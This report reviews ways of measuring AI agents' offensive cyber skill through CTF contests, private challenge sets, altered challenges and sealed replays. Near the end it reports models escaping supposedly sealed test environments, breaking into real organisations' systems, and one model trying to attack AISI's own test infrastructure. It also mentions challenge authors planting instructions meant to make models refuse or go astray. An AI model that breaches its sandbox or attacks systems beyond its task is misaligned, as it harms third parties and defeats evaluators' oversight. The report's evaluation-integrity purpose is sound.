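With enough agents and events, a tester can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 models and 38 general AI tests, using only models that had taken at least four. No model needs to take every test, as long as the tests taken by different models overlap enough.

Ho and colleagues' formula resembles the Rasch model but gives each test its own slope. The slope is steep if a test's tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then turns many failures into successes. This accounts for differing ranges of difficulty, but estimating the slope takes at least two reference agents of different ability at each event. Ho and colleagues also assume a single number can describe a model's ability, which they acknowledge is untrue. Claude models did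 better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Researchers have begun to use such methods on security tasks. Peters and Liu and colleagues applied them to old CTF challenges. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to their repair tasks and found three tiers of agents, with predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% on a task of median difficulty. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) also used the results to decide what to test next. When existing tasks could not measure the agents' abilities well, their system wrote new repair tasks of the right difficulty. Its estimates of ability were comparable to those from simpler approaches and required up to 29.5% fewer tasks.

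No published study appears to have linked a series of live contests in this way. Lee and colleagues came close, with six agents at five contests. But apparently only one of the six solved anything at SekaiCTF, so any estimate of how much harder that event was than the others would depend on that agent alone.

Estimating difficulty from the challenges' descriptions would take much less work, but it doesn't yet work well. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tried it on 5,230 tasks from 17 tests of AI agents, including cybersecurity tests. When the tasks came from a test their system had not seen before, as they would in a new contest, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the difficulty estimated from agents' results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

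### What happens to the challenges afterwards

After a contest ends, writeups appear, servers may close and records can disappear. Peters hoped to collect human solve times from contest websites, but most of the old pages were missing or inaccessible. A tester who may want to link the contest to later ones should save the challenge files, the results for each challenge and the human solve times while it is running.

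If the challenge files survive, someone may turn them into a static suite, as Zhang and colleagues did with Cybench. A later score can be compared with those from the live event if the model's training cutoff falls before the contest, the agent has the same budget and no web access, and the rebuilt challenges work in the same way. If the model was trained later, a higher score may reflect recall as well as skill. Its failures are still informative, because it failed even though the solutions may have been in its training data.

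Mixing the two kinds of score can distort an item-response model. Krsteski and Meyer warn that an estimate of a task's difficulty may also reflect how familiar the agents were with the task. If most of the results for an old contest come from models trained after its writeups appeared, the contest will look easier than it was, and models that took it live will look weaker than they were. The estimates should therefore use only results from models that could not have known the solutions.

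Old challenge sets can still reveal large changes. Recall of published writeups is unlikely to explain most of the rise on Cybench from 17.5% in 2024 to a perfect score on 35 of its tasks in 2026. But a ten-point rise between a model trained before the writeups appeared and one trained after could be due to recall alone.

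## Contests that AI agents nearly clear, and the supply of hard new challenges

An agent that solves every challenge in a contest can handle challenges of that difficulty, but its score doesn't show how much harder a challenge it could solve. This ceiling effect also makes agents hard to compare, because a strong agent and a much stronger one can both score 100%. Agents now solve every challenge in some live contests, so these contests need a supply of new challenges hard enough that agents don't solve them all.

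### What a perfect score hides

Suppose that one agent has a 95% chance of solving each challenge and another has a 99% chance. In contests with 20 challenges, their average scores would be 19 and 19.8, and both would solve all 20 in 29% of contests. Yet the second agent's odds of solving each challenge are 5.2 times as high. If that ratio held on harder challenges that the first agent solves only 20% of the time, the second would solve 57% of them. With 20 of these harder challenges, the average scores would be 4 and about 11. The agents that solved 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans may have differed this much in skill.

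Contests still need a winner, so most use dynamic scoring, in which a challenge loses value as more teams solve it. Include Security reports that the hardest challenges at BSidesSF are worth up to ten times as many points as the easiest. In a contest with 20 challenges, for example, every strong team might solve the same 18, which end up worth 50 points each, while the other two are worth 500 each. A strong team that solves neither of those two gets 900 points, and one that solves one of them gets 1,400. The ranking of the strong teams therefore depends on two challenges and gives about as much information as a test with two questions.

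When several teams solve every challenge, speed usually decides the ranking. At BSidesSF in 2026, the top ten teams had fully automated their play, and most challenges were solved within minutes of release. Their software checked the contest website for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted any flag that appeared in an agent's output. A consultant at Include Security, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same unaided play would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

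Speed matters because a faster attacker gives defenders less time to react. But a team can get faster by running more agents on better computers. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, argues that once AI comes close to solving everything, the remaining differences are flukes that arise because one team's model happened to take the right steps or the team could afford more tokens. To compare models by speed, a tester would have to run the same number of copies of each with the same computing power, which open contests don't do.

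### Three years of contests for company teams

The Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, an annual Hack The Box contest for companies' security teams, also shows teams getting closer to the ceiling. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* gives figures for three years:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median solve, hours after the start | 26.1 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Teams that solved every challenge | 2 | 3 | 15 |

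In 2026, 54 teams registered accounts for AI agents, including 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the 75 teams ranked from 26th to 100th. This doesn't prove that agents lifted teams into the top 25 because, as Pogorelec observes, the teams that brought agents were the ones that least needed help.

Hack The Box says its data "cannot isolate a single cause" for the earlier solves. The number and mix of challenges changed from year to year, as did the competitors, their preparation and their tools. The company still calls AI a leading accelerator, mainly because teams with AI worked faster than human-only teams at NeuroGrid, where teams chose whether to use AI.

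The timing of the changes doesn't show whether AI caused them. About four fifths of the fall in the median came between 2024 and 2025, but nearly all of the rise in full completions came a year later. AI could explain both if it first sped up work on the easier challenges and only later could solve the hardest. But a board with fewer or easier challenges could also produce more full completions. The median is particularly hard to interpret because it covers only successful solves. If agents help teams solve hard challenges they would otherwise have missed, and those solves come late in the event, the median moves later even though the teams have improved.

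These uncertainties weaken human teams as a yardstick for AI. An agent's place among the top 25 teams no longer compares it with people working without AI, because most of those teams have agents too. AI help also distorts human solve times, which can link one contest to another. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving challenges that take unaided people an hour. If AI help cuts people's time on every challenge by 47%, the same percentage as the fall in Hack The Box's median, a tester would put the agent's horizon at 32 minutes instead of an hour, although the agent is no worse. The tester can't correct for this with the company's figures, because they count time from the start of the event, not from when a team opened the challenge, and because nobody knows how much of the fall came from AI.

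Human speed was drifting before language models became useful, too. *The Death of the CTF* examines 423 of Hack The Box's "machines", vulnerable practice computers that players race to take over. Between March 2017 and October 2025, the time until the first player gained full control fell by about 16.5% a year. The paper compares machines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022:

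| Difficulty | Median before | Median after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 minutes | 29 minutes | −47% |
| Medium | 106 minutes | 73 minutes | −32% |
| Hard | 261 minutes | 191 minutes | −27% |
| Insane | 927 minutes | 303 minutes | −67% |

*The Death of the CTF* attributes much of this to AI, but acknowledges that the data show only a correlation. It argues partly that more players would have sped up all four levels equally, whereas the reduction grew with difficulty. But the reduction shrank from the easy level to the hard level, and the large drop at the top level is based on only 15 recent machines. The before-and-after comparison is also weak evidence of a sudden drop. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over four years apart, and a steady decline of 16.5% a year would cut times by more than half in that time. Times at three of the four levels fell by less than that.

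### Is there still a point in open contests?

Many players think that open online contests have lost their purpose. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) is an essay by a player who regularly finished in the top ten of prestigious contests until the end of 2025. It dates the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which could solve almost every medium-difficulty challenge and some hard ones. A simple program could start a copy of Claude on every challenge and leave the team to work on whatever was unsolved after an hour. Scores then began to reflect how well a team had automated its work and how much it could spend, sometimes more than they reflected its security skill.

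The essay also describes a loss of motivation among beginners and challenge authors. Beginners used to see themselves climb the scoreboard as they learned, but now they see automated teams above them. Authors have less reason to spend weeks on an elegant challenge if an agent will solve it in minutes. Debono adds that authors get little feedback when players hand the challenge to a model instead of attempting it. If skilled authors stop writing challenges, people who test AI will also lose their supply of new ones.

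Most of the essay's evidence is personal experience, without counts of solved challenges, though the BSidesSF results support its claims for contests of easy to medium difficulty. The essay also reports that PlaidCTF, where Claude solved nothing in April 2025, no longer takes place. If so, testers can't return to it to measure agents' progress.

The essay's complaint is mainly about measuring human skill. A scoreboard that mixes people and agents can't rank the human players, but a tester who runs an agent alone and logs its actions can still learn which new challenges it solves. The essay argues that contests are also a poor measure of AI skill, because anyone can download the software that coordinates the agents or have a model write it. A high place is therefore weak evidence of the entrant's engineering, but a contest can still test the underlying model.

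Debono's objection is more serious for AI testing because it concerns the supply of hard challenges. An author may spend months on a new idea, and a model released the day before the contest may then solve it on the first attempt. Debono believes that authors cannot write harder challenges as fast as models improve, and that trying makes contests less fun for people. OtterSec, the security company Debono writes for, has therefore set aside $100,000 for organisers who try other formats, and has become much more selective about sponsoring Jeopardy-style events.

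Include Security is more optimistic about the hardest events, where agents working alone still failed most challenges in spring 2026. Members of Organizers, a leading team that is now semi-retired, told the company that the best contests still had enjoyable challenges that resisted AI. They mentioned several kinds:

- Puzzles that require guesswork, with little similar material in the training data. People tend to dislike these too.
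- Attacks on symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Players have published fewer writeups about these.
- Challenges that depend on the inner workings of large programs, especially if the documentation is poor or contradicts the code.

*The CTF scene is dead* accepts that AI still fails at the hardest finals but argues that this is the wrong defence of the contests. Few people play in those finals, and they have to get through easier qualifying rounds first. If agents dominate the qualifiers, fewer of the people who could solve the hardest challenges will reach the finals.

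That argument is strong for human players, most of whom never reach an elite final. People testing AI agents need only a few hard events each year, so the hardest finals could be enough if organisers admit agents and keep finding new ideas. But all three positions date from before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the list of challenges that agents can't solve may already be shorter.

### Challenges written to defeat current models

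The players who spoke to Include Security said that challenge authors increasingly have to anticipate what the next model will be able to do. This keeps a contest interesting, but it makes scores a misleading record of progress. If authors choose challenges that agents can't solve, agents' scores fall even if their skill stays the same.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that authors draft 100 challenges. An agent has a 90% chance on each of 50 of them and a 10% chance on each of the other 50, so it would solve half of the full set on average. The authors now try the agent once on every draft and keep only those it fails. On average, that leaves 5 challenges from the easier half and 45 from the harder half. The agent's expected score on the 50 survivors is:

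(5 × 90% + 45 × 10%) ÷ 50 = 18%

The score has fallen from 50% to 18%, although the agent has not changed. Someone comparing this contest with the previous year's could conclude that AI was getting worse, or miss a real improvement that the selection had hidden.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. A second model might be just as good overall but fail on different challenges. If its strengths were unrelated to the first model's, it would still solve 50% of the remaining challenges and look far better. Real models share many strengths, so the difference would be smaller, but the model used for screening is always at a disadvantage.

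A reference agent only partly corrects for this. If the testers used an older agent that solved 60% of the easier challenges and none of the harder ones, its average score would fall from 30 out of 100 to 3 out of 50. The fall would correctly show that the contest was harder, but an adjustment based on so few solves would be very imprecise.

Some methods of resisting AI also change what a challenge tests. Challenge writers have planted text that prompts a model to refuse the task, or instructions meant to mislead it. According to *The CTF scene is dead*, agents have become better at noticing both. An agent that falls into such a trap has a real weakness, but its failure doesn't show that it lacked the skill to find the security flaw. A challenge with an unfamiliar cipher gives much better evidence of that skill, because the agent has to work out the attack without a template. Testers should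 ask organisers which models they used for screening and which challenges contain traps, and report results for the challenges with traps separately.

### Separate divisions, on-site events and attack-defence

Organisers have tried several ways to keep contests meaningful, including giving AI users their own division. In October 2026, Hackfest, a security conference in Quebec City, kept separate scoreboards for teams with and without AI agents at its contest, HFCTF. Hackfest's *HFCTF 2026* describes a 24-hour, on-site-only event for teams of six. The contest's organiser, dax (2026), reports in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* that twice as many players signed up for the division without AI as for the one with it, and that feedback was very positive. But the organisers had to act as "AI police", and not every challenge author was comfortable questioning teams suspected of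 cheating.

Both divisions attempted the same challenges. The organisers decided against a separate set because it would have required twice as many volunteer authors or twice as much work from each, and would probably have lowered the quality. Some teams in the AI division wanted more traps to test their agents, while others disliked the only two groups of challenges that had any.

A shared set of challenges provides solve times from people working without AI on the same new challenges, though it doesn't raise the maximum difficulty. Those times would again give AI testing a human baseline, if the ban on AI works. *The CTF scene is dead* describes such bans as almost impossible to enforce in open online events. Debono sees more scope for enforcement on site, where organisers can watch players and set physical challenges involving hardware. However, on-site events usually have far fewer players.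 HFCTF had under 250 in 2026, so few teams may solve its hardest challenges, which would make the solve times for those imprecise.

AI-only contests avoid the problem of policing people but provide no human comparison. They also need enough entrants, and CSAW's attracted only two teams.

Attack-defence contests have no fixed ceiling, because the task gets harder as opponents improve. King-of-the-hill contests, in which teams submit programs or strategies that compete over many rounds, also have no fixed ceiling. But the scores are relative, so they show only who did better in a given contest. If every agent became twice as fast at finding weaknesses, the ranking might not change. To measure that progress, a tester would have to keep an old agent in the contest as a fixed opponent.

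Debono also criticises how both formats are usually run. In attack-defence, results often depend less on finding or fixing weaknesses than on preparation and tricks, such as disguising a program so that rivals can't analyse it. King-of-the-hill contests often add up points from every round, which penalises a team that takes longer to find a better solution. At HFCTF, players complained that the king-of-the-hill challenge tied up a team member for the whole event, and most preferred the classic format.

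OtterSec favours challenges that measure how well a solution performs against other teams' solutions. Debono wrote a shooting game for one such challenge in June 2026. Teams had to work out how the game program communicated with its server, then build cheats and automated players to win matches. Debono thought the ranking reflected each team's effort well. But success also depended on game tactics, and it is unclear how to apply the idea to web security, binary exploitation or cryptography. Challenges that reward the shortest program or the fewest steps are also vulnerable to AI agents, because language models are good at gradually improving a solution.

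An option that takes less work is to widen the gap in points between easy and hard challenges, as KalmarCTF and LakeCTF have done. One challenge solved by a person can then be worth more points than all those that agents solve. This may preserve a contest between people for a while, but it makes the final ranking depend on even fewer challenges.

### The UK's hardest cyber range

AI models also reach the ceiling on tests other than contests. By May 2026, models had completed both of the earlier cyber ranges built by the AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the easier one, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run the first time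 AISI used the range.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Earlier ranges contained a deliberately planted route for the attacker, but this one did not, so the models had to find their own way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
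|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". It was too hard for one model and too easy for the next, with no score in between. The success rates separate GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but they can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a better hacker than GPT-6 Astra. As at BSidesSF, only speed and cost still distinguish the two Astra models. Because AISI ran the test itself, those figures are easier to interpret than the finishing order of teams with unknown budgets.

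Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the result. The range had automated security controls but no security team to detect and respond to an attack. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began much like an attacker who had already got inside, though without login details. AISI also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models. Its next version of Zero Energy will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

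AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can do at least this much. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed if it had been given more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI had given models up to 100 million tokens on its earlier ranges, and Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

A test with a wide range of difficulty reaches its ceiling more gradually than a single hard task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems and graded from Easy to Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, but neither solved an Elite challenge, so FrontierCyber can still measure further improvement. On Zero Energy, the success rate went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. A live contest could also leave room to measure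 improvement by including some challenges that its organisers expect nobody to solve, though organisers who write mainly for human players have little reason to spend months on them.

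## Private, purpose-built and replayed challenges as substitutes

Organisations that test AI have more reason than contest organisers to write challenges that may go unsolved for a while, and they can run them as often as they like. Four designs offer some of a live contest's protection against published solutions without limiting testing to a single weekend: a private set kept by an evaluator, challenges built for one study, altered versions of old challenges, and a replay of a contest's challenges in a sealed environment.

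### Private sets

AISI (2024) developed ten private, expert-written challenges because public ones might be in models' training data. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), AISI later moved from adapting public CTF challenges to building whole simulated networks because CTF challenges were too simple and unrealistic to test advanced models.

An evaluator that controls its own tasks can repeat them under the same conditions for years. AISI has results on its easier CTF tasks for models released since November 2022, averaged over ten runs for older models and five for newer ones. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. In February 2026, AISI used a suite of self-contained hacking tasks to estimate that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled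 every 4.7 months since late 2024. Live contests could show such a trend only if the same reference agent entered all of them.

As long as the challenges stay private, a model cannot recall or look up a published solution. But testing a commercial model means sending the challenges to the company that runs it, and the evaluator has to trust that company not to train on them.

Outsiders have to trust an evaluator that keeps its challenges private. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that private sets make independent verification harder. They propose publishing test questions as the numbers a model computes internally when it reads them, so that a model could answer the questions but not learn from them. This would not work for most CTF challenges, because an agent has to open and run the files. More practically, the evaluator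 could lend its set to another institute to check. The evaluator could also publish a digital fingerprint of the files before testing and release old challenges later, so that others could confirm the files had not changed.

A private set of challenges can become too easy to measure new models, even if nothing leaks. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, and without a limit on tokens per task, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to estimate their time horizons.

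### Replacing part of the set at a time

*LiveBench* (2024), a general test of language models with about 1,000 questions, stays fresh by replacing a sixth of its questions on average in each update, so the whole test changes roughly every six months. One early update replaced 132 questions, including all those from mathematics olympiads. Like CTF challenges, the questions all have objective answers that a program can check.

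A private hacking test might have 30 challenges and replace five each month. Any two consecutive versions would share 25 challenges, so the evaluator could tell whether the five new ones had made the set harder. After six months none of the original challenges would remain, so a comparison with the first version would have to go through each version in between, and each step would add some error. The evaluator could publish retired challenges so that outsiders could judge their quality.

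The main obstacle is the work of making new challenges. Five a month is 60 a year, and if each takes two weeks to write and test, that is a full-time job for two or three people. The hardest challenges can take months.

### Challenges built for one study

*AgentLSD* needed challenges for only one set of experiments. Its five researchers wrote 11 small websites with seven kinds of vulnerability and published neither the code nor the solutions before the trials. Every trial ran in a fresh container with a newly generated flag, a 30-minute limit and no search tools. Six models each attempted every challenge five times and captured 136 of 330 flags, or 41%.

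The repeated trials showed variation that a single contest run would have missed. GPT-5 solved five challenges every time, solved four others between one and three times, and never solved the other two. A single run could therefore have produced anywhere from five to nine solves, with an average of 6.4.

The researchers also ran the same websites with and without only one misleading item, such as a link to a fake administration page. On one easy challenge, a false error page raised the number of turns Google's Gemma-4 31B needed from about 10 to 49, although the model still solved the challenge in all five attempts. A contest normally offers each challenge in only one version, so an entrant can't make this comparison.

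OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B solved 65% of the trials in which it ignored the study's decoys and 28% of those in which it followed them. Unlike some of the study's other results, this is not a controlled comparison. Following a decoy may have caused some of the failures, but a model that is already stuck is also more likely to follow one.

The set's 11 challenges, all on web security, are also too few to rank similar models. The difference between GPT-5's 32 solves and Gemma's 28 could easily be due to chance. *AgentLSD* measures difficulty by how often the models succeeded, so it gives no comparison with people.

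The researchers have since released their framework and the raw traces, so anyone can check the work. But the traces contain solutions that future models may learn in training, so the challenges, which were new for this one study, are becoming another static suite.

### Altered versions of old challenges

Altering an existing challenge takes much less work than writing a new one. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what the program does. It can rename functions and variables, insert loops and functions that do nothing, or compress and encrypt parts of the code. The tool then runs the known solution to confirm that it still works.

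They made 24 versions, including the original, of each of 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and 2 from Cybench. Thirteen model configurations attempted every version five times, which gave 1,040 attempts for each type of change:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| With extra comments | 97.0% |
| With extra loops | 88.5% |
| With loops, conditions, functions and comments combined | 64.0% |
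| Renamed, with the same combination | 55.7% |
| Obfuscated with a separate tool | 28.4% |

Renaming made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on familiar names. They could still have remembered the solutions, because a method such as Bakery's three-letter shift works after renaming too. Altering a challenge stops a remembered flag from working only if the tester changes the flag, and stops a remembered method only if the tester changes the weakness.

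The larger falls don't measure recall either. In 97.9% of all failures, the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens. On the version with combined insertions, the models ran nearly twice as many commands as on the original, many of them to search the cluttered code. They probably failed because the work took longer, and with a larger token budget they might have solved many of the challenges they no longer solved. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that rephrasing tends to make tests less useful, and here the alterations also tested a different skill, finding relevant code among irrelevant code.

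A tester could separate the two effects by making the same changes to new, unpublished challenges. If scores fell more on old challenges than on new ones of similar difficulty, the extra fall would suggest that models had recognised the originals. Honarvar and colleagues did not include this comparison.

Altered challenges are the easiest of the four designs for outsiders to check, because the originals are public. Their supply is almost unlimited, but they do little to test higher levels of hacking skill. Models solved the 16 originals 98% of the time, and they kept solving three of them after obfuscation because those only required running a program.

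### A sealed replay

A sealed replay uses a real contest's challenges after the event, in an environment without internet access. The tester saves the files during the contest, gets the server software from the organisers, gives each challenge a new flag and confirms that the organisers' solution works. Agents can then attempt the set as many times as the tester's budget allows.

Running the replay within days, before writeups circulate, limits the damage if the model turns out to have internet access. If the model is properly cut off from the internet, its age matters more than the date of the replay. A tester who has saved the weights of a model that predates the contest can repeat the experiment indefinitely, but a model trained after the writeups appeared may have seen the solutions in training.

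Unlike a private set, a replay comes with results from human teams. But those teams could search the web for documentation and the sealed agent can't, so the comparison would be unfair unless the tester gave the agent offline reference material.

The design also depends on the organisers sharing their server software. At Cyber Apocalypse, for example, a tester with only the downloadable files could have replayed about a third of the challenges. When organisers share the software, other researchers can also get it and check the results.

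Nobody appears to have published a full sealed replay with repeated runs. The closest case is the second attempt at the William & Mary contest, in which an agent retried the five challenges it had failed. The agent received human guidance, and its score could not fall because it retried only its failures, so the attempt could not measure its reliability.

### Why private challenges still need safeguards

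Keeping challenges private doesn't stop an agent from finding a flag left in the test environment or attacking the software that runs the test. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

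Testers can also be wrong about whether an environment is sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six runs, Claude models got online from environments that should have been closed, or while working with them, and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the environments, noticed the open connection until the review in July, although the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic counted only runs that led to a break-in, so the number with a working connection may be higher.

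Anthropic began the review because agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment in July 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026).

Angulo and colleagues conclude that the maker of a test can't guarantee its integrity for everyone who later runs it. Whoever reports a score therefore has to say whether, for that run, they blocked network access, removed answers from the test environment, reviewed the transcripts and monitored the environment's boundary from outside. Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions to the model as a safeguard, because they work only if the model obeys. Of 21 documents on tests in which a model could have acquired answers during the run, only one fully described its controls.

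For a private CTF set, this means trying every route to the internet before the first run, generating a new flag for each attempt, keeping outside logs, and reading the traces.

### The designs compared

| Design | Can the model have learned the solution in training? | Can the agent find it online? | Repeated runs | Who outside can check | When it wears out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live contest | No, unless it leaked early | Only if someone leaks it | A few copies at once | Other entrants, during the event | When writeups appear |
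| Static suite | Yes, if trained after the writeups | Yes, unless the tester blocks access | Unlimited | Anyone | Already exposed to newer models |
| Private set | Only after a leak | Only after a leak | Unlimited | Only people the evaluator admits | After a leak, or when agents solve everything |
| Built for one study | Not before release | Not before release | Unlimited | Anyone, after release | For models trained after release |
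| Altered old challenges | Often the method, sometimes the flag | Yes, in writeups of the original | Unlimited | Anyone | When the originals become too easy |
| Sealed replay | Not if the model predates the contest | Not if the seal holds | Unlimited while the model is available | Anyone with the server software | For models trained after the writeups |

None of the designs prevents an agent from using a familiar template, or from stumbling on a flag that the author left exposed.

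### A combined procedure

A tester could use a live contest for the first score and a replay for experiments that a contest doesn't allow. The following procedure combines parts of the studies discussed so far, but nobody appears to have carried out all of it.

1. Before the contest, the testers choose a new agent and a reference agent whose weights they can keep. They publish their plan and arrange to receive the server software.
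2. In the first hours of the contest, they enter five separate copies of each agent, using a proxy so that one copy's solves don't affect the others. This gives a score on fresh challenges and an estimate of how much it varies.
3. After the contest, they rebuild the challenges in a sealed environment and run the new agent five times unchanged, five times with a larger budget and five times with a different harness. If the unchanged agent's score differs clearly from its live score, something in the rebuilt set is probably wrong.
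4. At the next contest, they enter the same reference agent again and use its odds of success to adjust for the change in difficulty.

The model fees would be modest at 2025 prices. The best agent at William & Mary cost about $96 for 17 challenges, or $5.65 each. Step 2 requires ten runs per challenge and step 3 another 15, so a contest with 40 challenges would take 1,000 attempts and cost about $5,600. Harder challenges could cost much more. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its more difficult CTF tasks, 20 times its limit on the easier ones.

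Reading the traces could be the larger burden. At ten minutes each, 1,000 traces would take one person about four working weeks. The testers could save time by reading only the successful attempts and a sample of the failures, and using a language model to flag suspicious traces. They would also have to rebuild the servers, which could take days for a difficult contest.

Even then, one pair of contests would give only a rough comparison if the reference agent solved only a few challenges. The procedure would not show whether an agent could move through a defended company network. It also could not separate the two agents if both solved every challenge. The testers could then run both agents on a harder private set, but outsiders could not check the result.
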